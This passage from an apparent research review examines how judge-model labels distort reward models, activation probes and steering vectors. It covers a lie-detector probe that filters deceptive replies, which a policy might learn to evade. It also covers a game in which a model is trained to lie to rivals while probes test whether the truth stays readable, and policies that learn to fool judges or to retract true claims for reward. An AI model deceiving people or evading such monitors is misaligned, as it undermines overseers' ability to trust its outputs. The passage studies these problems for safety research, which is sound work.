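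The extra training pairs described earlier, which penalised each feature, helped with only some of them. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these two features more often than people did, so the extra pairs made them favour the features too rarely. A developer should therefore find out how much people like a feature before training a reward model to penalise it.

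### Preference leakage between related models

Bias can also enter through preference leakage, which occurs when a judge overrates a student model because the student was trained on the output of a model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this bias in *Preference Leakage*.

To measure it, they trained one student on data from model *i* and another on data from model *j*, then had judges related to each generator compare the students. Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge *j* gives student *i*, and A(i) for the average of the two win rates that student *i* receives. The preference leakage score is

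½ [(WR(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (WR(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

For example, if each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. If the two judges agree on the win rates, the score is 0.

The table shows scores for students based on Mistral 7B, averaged over two benchmarks. The original generators were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

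| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In all these tests, the student learned to imitate replies that the generator wrote. When the generator instead chose the better of two existing replies and the student trained on those choices with DPO, the score was only 5.2%. Labels therefore seem to pass on much less of a model's preferences than text does. However, the student in the DPO experiment trained on a fixed set of pairs, so it could not search for new replies that the judge would overrate.

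Much of the effect came from style and formatting. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the students' replies to remove their style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small classifier identified which student had written a reply 82.4% of the time.

The leakage score cannot detect a preference that both judges share, because such a preference raises a student's win rate equally under both judges. For Mistral students trained on data from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1%. This could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both favoured the same style. A low leakage score is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than a comparison with human ratings.

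### Removing bias directions from a reward model

Developers can also try to remove a bias after training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a way to do this on five reward models. To find the direction for hedging, they compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure" with the same answers stated directly. They took the difference-of-means vector between the two groups and scaled it to length 1. If *p* is this vector and *h* is the reward model's final-layer activations for a reply, the corrected activations are

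h′ = h − (p·h) p

The reward model then computes its score from h′, which has no component along the direction *p*. No judge has to label the pairs, because the researchers already know which version contains the hedge.

Before the correction, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Afterwards, all five models penalised hedging less. The correction also reduced length bias, which differed between models. An older reward model preferred long answers, but several newer ones, trained to avoid that bias, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. The correction worked against answer-position bias in three of the five models.

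Correcting all three biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to maths problems, the length correction raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Picking the best of 64 is a mild form of optimisation, and the study did not train a policy against a corrected reward model.

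Two biases remained, one towards agreeing with the user and one towards the styles of particular language models. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, it still favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing a direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. Scores correlated weakly with how typical a reply was of a given language model's writing, at about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 in individual cases.

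Removing a direction can destroy useful information too. Fein and colleagues checked whether the reward models preferred statements of high confidence when an answer was correct. The correction raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The method works best on a simple feature that the developer can name in advance and has tested on the reward model being corrected.

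### Preference labels checked by a lie detector

It may be better to correct labels before a reward model learns from them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) trained a probe on correctly labelled examples to flag deceptive replies. Flagged replies went to a careful labeler who usually rejected lies, and the rest went to a cheap labeler who was easily fooled. Both labelers were simulated. When a lie was paired with a truthful reply, the labels favoured the lie 73% of the time if the probe had missed it and 12% if the probe had caught it. If the probe catches 60% of lies, the labels favour the lie in only 36% of pairs overall, but most of these errors involve lies the probe missed.

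When the probe caught more lies, the reward model had less of a preference for undetected lies over honest replies, and the policy told such lies less often. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The starting policy's honesty mattered about as much as the reward model's preference. Probes trained on a different dataset also caught most lies, but for Qwen models they flagged more than 30% of truthful replies when set to catch 90% of lies.

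GPT-4o labelled which of the trained policies' replies were deceptive, and the probe determined which of those counted as undetected, so the rates depend on the errors of both. The probe was not used in the final reinforcement learning, where a policy might learn to evade it. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass a screening model and still make the model trained on it misaligned, so screening the data does not guarantee a safe result either.

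## Probes: can a probe be better than its labels, and who could tell?

The lie detector in the previous section learned from correct labels. Most developers who want a probe don't have correct labels, so they use labels from a judge model. The resulting probe can still catch items that the judge missed, as one did in the worked example of missed fabrications, but those detections count as false alarms when the probe is tested against the judge's labels.

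Whether a published score can show that a probe is better than its labels depends on who labelled the training data, who labelled the test data and what people checked. Three research teams made different choices. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented details while a model is writing (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*). McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*). Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as the reward for training a policy (*Features as Rewards*).

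| Study | Training labels | Test labels | Human check of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet with web search | Claude 4 Sonnet, plus some questions with known answers | 50 labels |
| McKenzie and colleagues | GPT-4o, which also wrote the texts | GPT-4o | 20 items from each of six test sets |
| Prasad and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | Over 500 spot checks, with no agreement rate |

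### Hallucination probes with labels from Claude

Obeso and colleagues wanted to detect when a language model invents names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities. They gave several models thousands of questions on medicine, law, biography and other subjects, and asked for as many specifics as possible, which encourages fabrication. Claude then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them, and marked each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated.

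The instructions told Claude to be sceptical of obscure claims and to mark them as unverifiable when in doubt. This rule is likely to cause systematic errors, because a true but obscure detail, such as the date of a minor court ruling, can get the same label as a made-up one.

The probe scores each token from its activations at a layer near the end of the network, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. On answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. A second version, trained along with small LoRA matrices inside the model, reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, a method that samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. At a cutoff that flags 10% of the supported entities, the LoRA probe found 72% of the hallucinated ones. All these figures were calculated by treating Claude's labels as correct.

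Obeso and colleagues audited those labels in two ways. First, a person labeled 50 examples without seeing Claude's labels and matched 42 of them (84%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 71% to 92%. Second, the researchers had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them, such as wrong dates. Claude caught 729 of these errors (80.6%) and also flagged 15.8% of the entities in parts without planted errors.

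All 175 planted errors that Claude missed were in entities it never picked out for checking. Whenever it did pick out an entity that contained a planted error, it gave the right verdict. The test scores the probe only on the entities that Claude picked out. If Claude skips natural fabrications as often as planted ones, about a fifth of the natural ones never enter the test, and the probe's score doesn't depend on whether it flags them.

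Entities that Claude skipped do less harm in training. They count as ordinary background text, which has a tenth of the weight of a labelled entity, so training penalizes the probe only slightly for flagging them. The probe could therefore still catch some fabrications that Claude overlooked, but this test cannot show whether it does.

### How high could a perfect probe score?

Obeso and colleagues write that labeling errors create a "performance ceiling" that limits both the training and the evaluation. We can estimate the ceiling on the test score by assuming that Claude's errors are random. Take 1,000 entities, of which 200 are fabricated. Claude labels those 200 correctly and also flags 15.8% of the 800 sound ones, which is 126. Of the 326 flagged entities, 61% are fabricated and 39% are sound. A perfect probe ranks every real fabrication above every supported entity. It has no way to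 distinguish the 126 false flags from other sound entities, so it ranks them correctly only half the time:

AUC of a perfect probe = 0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.5 ≈ 0.81

The LoRA probe scored 0.90, which is higher than a perfect probe could score under these assumptions. A perfect probe would reach 0.90 if about 40% of the entities were fabricated, but Claude would then flag half of all entities. Half seems high, given that Prasad and colleagues found that Gemini labelled 35% of a smaller model's claims as unsupported or unverifiable on similar questions.

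Claude may flag fewer correct entities in ordinary answers than it did in the Wikipedia passages. Some of its flags in the passages may also have been right, if a planted error made a neighbouring detail wrong too. But Obeso and colleagues expect Wikipedia facts to be easier to verify than ordinary answers, which would make false flags more common in the answers.

The remaining explanation is that Claude's false flags follow a pattern that the probe has learned. The obvious candidate is obscurity. Claude cannot confirm an obscure fact, so it may flag the fact even when it is true. The model that wrote the fact is also unsure of it, and the probe can detect that uncertainty in the activations. Part of the 0.90 would then reflect how well the probe predicts Claude's false flags.

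Relabelling by a second model gives mild evidence that the probe on Llama-3.3-70B did not pick up quirks peculiar to Claude 4 Sonnet. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the probe scored 0.941 on Opus's labels and 0.933 on Sonnet's. A probe that had picked up Sonnet's quirks should have scored lower on Opus's labels. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both Claude models make.

Probes trained on one model's answers also worked on the answers of other models, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Obeso and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes capture general features of factuality. But Claude labelled the answers of all five models in the study, so a probe that had learned patterns specific to Claude's labelling would transfer too.

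### Tests with known answers

The best evidence that the probes learned more than Claude's habits comes from mathematics. Obeso and colleagues tested them on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark with known answers. A language model still marked the answers, but the mistakes Claude makes about obscure facts are unlikely when the task is to decide whether a final number is right. The probes' training data contained no mathematics. On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.864 and the LoRA probe 0.875, compared with 0.793 for semantic entropy. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe did no better than semantic entropy, with both at about 0.85.

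Claude's habit of doubting obscure dates would not help a probe recognize a wrong solution to an equation, so the probes must have learned something related to correctness. This may be the probed model's uncertainty, which tends to accompany both invented citations and wrong calculations. The result supports the view that labeling errors at least partly cancel out. It does not show that the probe is more accurate than Claude about entities, because a probe that detects uncertainty well could still flag every true fact the probed model is unsure of. To show that, someone would have to collect entities on which Claude and the probe disagree and check which is right.

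The researchers also tried the probe as a safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with reference answers. Whenever a token's score crossed a threshold, they stopped Llama-3.3-70B and recorded "I don't know" as its answer. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the answers it gave. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, and the researchers consider the probe too unreliable for practical use.

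### High-stakes probes with labels from GPT-4o

McKenzie and colleagues used a judge model, GPT-4o, to write the texts as well as label them. It wrote pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low, and turned each into a message that someone might send. In one pair, a coastal town is trying to stop a chemical plant from dumping waste, and a teacher is trying to revive her pupils' interest in composting. GPT-4o then rated each message's stakes, and its own confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. They kept the messages with a stakes rating of 1–3 or 8–10 and a confidence of at least 8, which left about 8,000 for training. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B.

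For the test, GPT-4o rated and filtered six existing datasets in much the same way. They included medical notes, social media posts and harmful requests. The probe's AUC was above 0.99 on new synthetic messages and averaged about 0.916 on the six datasets. Because GPT-4o supplied the labels in both cases, the drop mainly reflects how well the probe works on unfamiliar text. It doesn't measure how often GPT-4o's labels are wrong.

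Adding a few dozen examples from a target dataset to the training data raised the scores. GPT-4o had labelled those examples too, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-4o labels that dataset.

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes "may simply learn to replicate GPT-4o's specific interpretation" of high stakes. Their main defence is a comparison with human ratings. The paper's main contributors rated 20 items from each test set, with two reviewers per item. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of the items and with each other on 77.6%.

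It may seem odd that people agree with a language model more often than with each other, but this is what independent disagreements would produce. There are only two possible labels, so two reviewers who both reject GPT-4o's label must agree with each other. Let *x* be the share of items on which both reject it. Each reviewer rejects it 13.3% of the time, so

agreement between reviewers = 1 − 2(0.133 − x)

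An agreement of 77.6% gives *x* ≈ 2%, which means both reviewers contradicted GPT-4o on only two or three of the 120 items. If their disagreements with GPT-4o were unrelated, chance would give 0.133² ≈ 1.8%. Most of the disagreements therefore look like individual judgment calls. This supports the labels, although the reviewers had worked on the project together and outsiders might understand "high stakes" differently.

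Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful replies. Many of them depend on cultural background. One asks for a funny story about sati, the historical practice of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. The reviewers agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time and with each other 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Nobody can tell whether the probe is better than its labels on prompts like these until people agree on what the labels should be.

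### What dropping the unsure items hides

All the test results and human ratings leave out the items that GPT-4o rated in the middle of the scale or with low confidence, but a probe in use would have to score those too. Suppose GPT-4o gives clear ratings to 700 of 1,000 messages and is right about 90% of them, but would be right about only 60% of the other 300. People who check the filtered set will find 90% accuracy, but the figure for all the messages is 81%. The probe's AUC is probably too high as well, because the test set leaves out borderline messages, which are harder to rank.

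The filter also makes confident errors a larger share of the errors that remain, because it removes many items on which GPT-4o was unsure and keeps those on which it was confidently wrong. If GPT-4o mistakes a coded threat for a joke and gives it a stakes rating of 2 with full confidence, the message stays in the training data as a low-stakes example. Similar threats stay in the test data with the same label, so a probe that calls them low-stakes is marked correct.

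Obeso and colleagues used a related filter in one of their tests, keeping only short trivia questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. The LoRA probe's AUC of 0.98 on that test therefore doesn't cover questions that the model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, where a warning might be most useful.

### Probes as a reward, with Gemini grading the result

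Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B to score well on their probes, so that it would hallucinate less and correct itself when it did. They first had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions four times each. Gemini extracted nearly 5 million claims from the answers and checked each claim twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the researchers marked the claim as having insufficient information. This removed Gemini's inconsistent verdicts, but if Gemini made the same mistake in both checks, the mistake stayed in the labels.

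Gemma then reviewed each unsupported claim and corrected it, retracted it or kept it, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. The researchers used all these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. One finds claims in a text, another flags the hallucinated ones, and the other two predict Gemini's grades for corrections and for retractions.

During reinforcement learning, those last two probes provided the main part of the reward, after Gemma had checked that the text was readable and relevant. The probes read the activations of the original Gemma, not those of the policy, so the policy could not raise its reward by changing its activations alone. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini would have cost at least $344,000.

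Finally, Gemini extracted and checked the claims in the trained policy's answers and graded its corrections. By this count, hallucinations fell by 58%, and the researchers divide the reduction into three parts:

- The policy's answers contained fewer hallucinations even without any corrections (10 points).
- When the system inserted a correction into an unfinished answer, the rest of that answer contained fewer hallucinations (35 points).
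- The corrections and retractions resolved some of the hallucinations that remained (13 points).

Training on the probes' reward accounts for only part of the 58% reduction. Gemma without that training already achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The 58% also relies on sampling 32 corrections for each flagged claim and using the one the probes scored highest.

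Prasad and colleagues note that their evaluation uses the same prompts and tools as their data collection, so most labels are "internally consistent by construction". The 58% therefore measures the policy by the same standard that the probes were trained to reproduce. The fall in Gemini's count shows that the policy did more than exploit errors peculiar to the probes. But it may also have learned to write false claims or poor corrections that Gemini accepts, just as another policy learned to fool gpt-oss-120b.

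An appendix describes more than 500 human spot checks of Gemini's work, on random examples. The checkers repeated the web search, looked at whether Gemini had extracted a sensible claim, and assessed its label and explanation. The sample is ten times the size of the one in the human check by Obeso and colleagues, but the paper gives no agreement rate, so readers cannot tell whether the checkers rejected 1% of the labels or 20%. The check was also not blind, because the checkers could see Gemini's label and explanation. The paper does not report how many of the checks covered the trained policy's answers, where any exploited errors would appear.

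The published results show that training made the model more likely to abandon sound claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. In the runs behind the 58% figure, the probes wrongly flagged about 0.9 sound claims per answer. The untrained Gemma stood by 29–44% of these claims, while the trained policy retracted or "corrected" almost all of them. The reward encouraged this because standing by a claim earned nothing, even if the claim was true.

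The 58% figure allows for this by counting each abandoned true claim as a new hallucination, but users would still see the policy retract true claims. In one answer, the policy discussed *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, and then wrote that it was not familiar with any such case. The researchers found that contradictions like this derailed about 3% of the answers with inserted corrections.

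Tests with answer keys showed little change in general ability. Accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad exam, and rose from 72.3% to 73.0% on grade-school maths problems. None of these tests covers long factual answers. The researchers also compared the overall quality of long answers before and after training, but they again used Gemini as the judge. The trained policy won 50.9% of those comparisons.

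The researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 corrections for each flagged claim, then chose the best using either the probes' scores or Gemma's own written scores. Choosing by the probes' scores resolved about 34% of the hallucinations that the monitoring had caught, compared with about 22% for Gemma's scores. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written scores hallucinated more than before. The probes were therefore better judges than Gemma, whose activations they read. Gemini's grades can't show whether the probes were also better than Gemini, which supplied their labels.

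### When two properties coincide in the training data

Some of a probe's mistakes have causes other than wrong labels. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to test their high-stakes probe. The probe gave a high-stakes rating to a question from someone who had used an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe rated the question as low-stakes.

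"Emergency" was one of the words that best predicted high stakes in the messages that GPT-4o wrote. A classifier that only counted words sorted those messages by stakes with 88.9% accuracy. The researchers had filtered out the messages that depended most on such words, but some messages like that evidently remained. Even if every label were correct, a probe trained on these messages could learn to respond to the word as well as to the danger.

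In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied the extreme case, "perfect aliasing", in which two properties coincide in every training example. The training data then cannot determine which property the probe measures.

The experiment uses a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and another player asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter from a code that changes each time, so no letter always stands for the same bit.

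Suppose a developer trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In those, the true bit and the answer that the rules prescribe are always the same, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer get identical labels. With rivals, the two are always opposite, and therefore

AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, over three training runs. It ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. A developer who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model had learned to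 hide the truth, although the true bit was still easy to read.

The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two properties may not explain the whole improvement. Training it also required correct labels for conversations in which the model lies, and a developer may have none. The game is much simpler than real deception. The prompt contains the secret bit, so the mixed probe may only be detecting a copy of that bit from the prompt.

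Perfect aliasing does not always make a probe learn the wrong property. Under two other policies, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally conversations still had truth AUCs of 0.82 and 0.97. Ordinary validation cannot predict which property a probe will learn. Jayabahu compared two probes trained under different instructions on Llama-3.1-8B. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same set of rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

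A probe built from a judge model's labels may track the truth or the judge's verdict, which match whenever the judge is right. If a developer drops the doubtful items and the judge is right about nearly all the rest, a probe for either property can get a high test score. An audit of the remaining labels will find few errors, but the probe may still repeat the judge's mistakes on the kinds of items that the developer dropped. To find out which property the probe tracks, the developer needs items that the judge gets wrong, with correct labels from another source.

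### Correcting the labels of a reasoning probe

Correcting wrong labels lowered one miss rate by less than two points in the comparison mentioned earlier, from *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. If wrong labels were the main cause of the probe's mistakes, correcting them should have made a clear difference. The study's probes read the activations of 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as the models work on hard maths problems. The main probe predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

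To learn why an attempt had failed, the researchers went back to various points in the reasoning and had the model continue from each one several times. In some failed attempts, the model could still reach the right answer up to a certain step but almost never after it. Others were near misses, where the model could still succeed from every point tested. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the main probe wrongly predicted success for 81% of the attempts ruined by a single step and 47% of the near misses. After the researchers corrected the grading errors, the probe still made this mistake more often on the ruined attempts.

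A different training target was associated with a much larger change. The researchers trained another probe on the same layers, but for failed attempts its target was the share of new continuations that succeeded instead of the final result. The main probe rated a ruined attempt as more likely to succeed than a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the new probe. The two probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the new target may not explain the whole reversal.

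Still, this suggests that what a label records can matter more than whether a few labels are wrong. The main probe's labels mark every failed attempt as wrong, so even perfectly accurate labels contain no information about which attempts the model could have rescued.

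## Steering vectors: what else does the vector change?

Unlike a probe, which only reads a model's activations, a steering vector changes them, so it can affect everything the model writes. If a judge model's errors have mixed a second property, such as tone, into the vector, steering also shifts that property in every output, even in replies unrelated to the behaviour the developer wanted to change.

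In the worked example of missed fabrications, the biased judge's labels gave the vector (1.54, −0.66), which points partly towards hesitancy. In a probe, the hesitancy component changes the verdict only for texts near the cutoff. In steering, if we subtract enough of the vector to move the average fabrication to where the average honest text lies, we also raise confidence by 43% of the distance between the average hesitant text and the average confident one. Subtracting less reduces both effects in proportion, so any strength that moves fabrications towards honest text also raises confidence.

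### Where the judge enters

Developers can use a language model to write the contrasting examples, label or filter them, choose the layer and strength, and score the steered text.

A model that writes the examples can introduce a bias even if every label is correct. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, a language model writes replies that express each concept on a list, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and ordinary replies that do not. If the model writes more elaborately when it has to include a concept, the steering vector will also partly represent elaborate writing.

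Systematic labelling errors rotate the vector, as in the example above, while random errors only shorten it. Anderson and colleagues tried to repair corrupted vectors with a robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre of their group. When labels had been swapped, the robust average restored much of the vector's length but left its angle about the same. It would probably do little to correct for a biased judge, because confident fabrications are ordinary texts and so are not outliers.

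Researchers can also filter vectors after building them. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours and steered only with those that significantly shifted a judge's score for the behaviour they targeted. This excluded 15 vectors for each of two Gemma models and 20 for a Qwen model. A filter like this drops vectors whose effects the judge fails to detect and keeps vectors whose effects it wrongly scores as the intended behaviour.

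*Steering LLMs?* (2026) tried 20 strengths for each vector and kept the one that GPT-4o rated highest. Choosing a strength this way does not change the vector's direction, but if the judge likes the side effect, it will tend to favour a strength that produces more of it.

Errors in the final scoring of the steered model's outputs don't change the vector, but they make the measurement of its effects wrong. If the same judge also labelled the examples used to build the vector, it may count the side effect as success.

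### Three pipelines and their human checks

Two recent papers describe their whole pipeline, as does Venhoff and colleagues' study of reasoning habits. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered models towards evil, humorous, passionate and other personas. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, investigated why a vector works on some prompts but not others.

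| Study | Source of the contrasting examples | Scoring of steered text | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks, GPT-4o labelled the reasoning | Apparently GPT-4o | None reported |
| Izawa and colleagues | Replies to prompts that ask for a persona or a neutral style | GPT-4.1-mini, two scores from 0 to 100 | Three people, 60 pairs for each score |
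| Gao and colleagues | Replies with and without an instruction to express a concept | Llama-3.3-70B, three labels | One person, 102 outputs |

Venhoff and colleagues averaged activations over at most about ten tokens per labelled passage, starting with the token just before it. This gives the opening words a lot of weight, so a backtracking vector is more likely to partly represent words such as "Wait". However, they avoided early layers in which the vectors closely resembled particular tokens. They also measured the share of the text that showed each behaviour, so longer reasoning would not raise the score by itself. Still, the vectors for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty were moderately similar, so steering a model to backtrack more may also make it express more uncertainty.

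Izawa and colleagues found that they could control a persona by steering only three attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They compared methods by the average persona score each could reach while GPT-4.1-mini rated the text's coherence at 80 or more. For the humorous persona on a Qwen model, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the usual method of steering a layer's full activations.

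The human judges agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 92.8% of the persona comparisons and 91.7% of the coherence comparisons. However, every pair had one reply that GPT-4.1-mini had scored above 80 and one it had scored between 10 and 30. The agreement therefore shows that the model gets large differences right, but it doesn't test whether people can tell a coherence of 75 from one of 85. Smaller differences like this matter because the comparison of methods depends on a cutoff at 80.

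Many low-coherence replies also had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. One printed example asks neighbours to support a local bookshop and includes the line "YOU GUYS! YOU GUYS!! YOU GUYS??!!!" The judge gave it 99 for passion and about 85 for coherence, which is above the cutoff.

### What one annotator can establish

Gao and colleagues had their judge sort outputs into normal replies, replies related to the target concept, and corrupted text. A person independently labelled 102 of the outputs using the same instructions and definitions, and agreed with the judge on 94% of them.

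The reported figures are consistent with 96 matches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 97% for the agreement rate. The judge had called half of the sample corrupted, and nonsense is easy to recognise. On the other 51 outputs, the person agreed with the judge on 46, or 90%. Agreement was lowest for outputs the judge called normal, at 21 out of 25.

This check shows that the judge applies its instructions much as a person would, at least on this sample. It doesn't test whether the instructions measure the right thing. Under the instructions, a reply succeeds if it contains or relates to the concept, so both the judge and the person would pass a reply that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge for no reason. There is also no label for a change in tone or length, so neither the judge nor the person could record one. Because there was no second annotator, the six disagreements could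 be the judge's mistakes or the person's.

### Problems that appear without a judge

Some weaknesses of steering don't come from judge models. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering vectors on two chat models, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They measured the gap between a model's scores for the two answer options, so no judge graded the results. A language model had, however, written most of the questions.

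On several datasets, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. Some vectors also worked much better when the target answer was option B, and others when it was option A, even though the target answer had appeared equally often in each position in the training data. A vector can therefore contain an unwanted component even when its training data is balanced.

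The two models are old, but later work has found similar unevenness. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviours often follow curves in activation space, which a straight vector cannot track. Their curved method outperformed straight steering on two small models, though they measured its effect on open-ended text by the change in a judge's score.

Gao and colleagues propose that each prompt has its own ideal direction towards a concept, and that a shared vector deviates from it in ways that can help on one prompt and hinder on another. In their tests, prompts with similar ideal directions were no more likely than others to need a similar steering strength (the correlation was −0.03).

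When Gao and colleagues removed the deviating part of the vector, the judge detected the concept only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed intact up to higher strengths. Developers who choose vectors because a judge detects the concept at low strengths will therefore tend to choose ones with more unrelated content.

### Different vectors, similar scores

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector's success cannot reveal which direction inside the model represents a concept. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in activations into a change in the model's scores for the next token. Steering with vector *v* at strength α changes those scores by about αJv. If *J* maps some direction v₀ to zero, then

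J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so *v* and v + v₀ have the same effect. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever at least one v₀ exists. The argument holds exactly only for small changes.

To test this, they steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and had existing classifiers score the text. Adding a random direction at right angles to the vector changed the scores by about 0.12 standard deviations on average. This is weak evidence, because the added direction had a length of 1 and may have been much shorter than the vector.

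Comparing two ways of extracting the vector is more informative. Difference-of-means vectors and vectors from principal component analysis pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but their trait scores differed by about 0.25 standard deviations at most. Two vectors would also score alike if neither affected the trait much, so this result is informative only for traits where steering clearly worked. In another test on several kinds of prompts, adding a random direction changed truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations.

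Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured the next-token scores directly, this time adding a random direction as long as the vector. The scores moved 54% to 105% as far as the original steering had moved them, so the outputs were far from identical. The paper treats the result as evidence of equivalence because replacing the vector with a random one moved the scores further. But replacing the vector also removes its own effect. If all directions affected the output equally, then by Pythagoras's theorem, adding a random direction would move the scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as far as replacing the vector. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73, as expected if the added directions affected the output as much as any others.

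The experiments therefore do not establish that these vectors are interchangeable. They suggest that a trait score is a poor way to tell vectors apart, since vectors with similar scores can point in very different directions. If a judge supplies the score, a vector for honesty and a vector for whatever the judge mistakes for honesty may both score well.

### AxBench and the difference of means

AxBench reports that simple methods such as difference of means outperform sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features. A difference-of-means vector contains everything that separates the replies written to express a concept from ordinary ones, including any habits of the model that wrote them. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without those replies, so it is less likely to pick up the habits.

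This matters most for AxBench's concept detection test, because a language model generates the test texts in the same way as the training texts. In the steering test, GPT-4o rates the steered replies from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. A good score means that the vector brings the concept into readable, relevant replies. None of the three ratings measures whether the vector also makes the replies longer, more confident or more flattering.

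*Steering LLMs?* uses the same three ratings but reaches the opposite ranking, finding that sparse autoencoders can outperform the simple baselines. The order of the methods therefore depends on details such as the choice of feature and strength, not just on GPT-4o's preferences. But neither ranking accounts for side effects.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures how much each steering method changes the target behaviour and how much it damages the model's language quality, abilities and safety. Some steering methods beat ordinary prompting on existing benchmarks, but on this broader test, none achieved more of the target behaviour than prompting did without causing more side effects overall.

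Sharing a grader can also make different tests look alike. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that whether two benchmarks were both scored by a language model was a better predictor of similar results than whether they tested the same concept. The finding barely changed when the researchers used a different judge for four of the benchmarks. Benchmarks that use a judge may resemble each other in other ways, for example by asking for open-ended answers.

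### Does a causal effect validate the vector?

Defenders of steering can reply that it is an experiment, whereas a probe only finds a correlation. If adding a vector makes a model more honest, the vector evidently affects honesty. *Steering LLMs?* uses this argument when it treats successful steering as confirmation that a feature's label is right.

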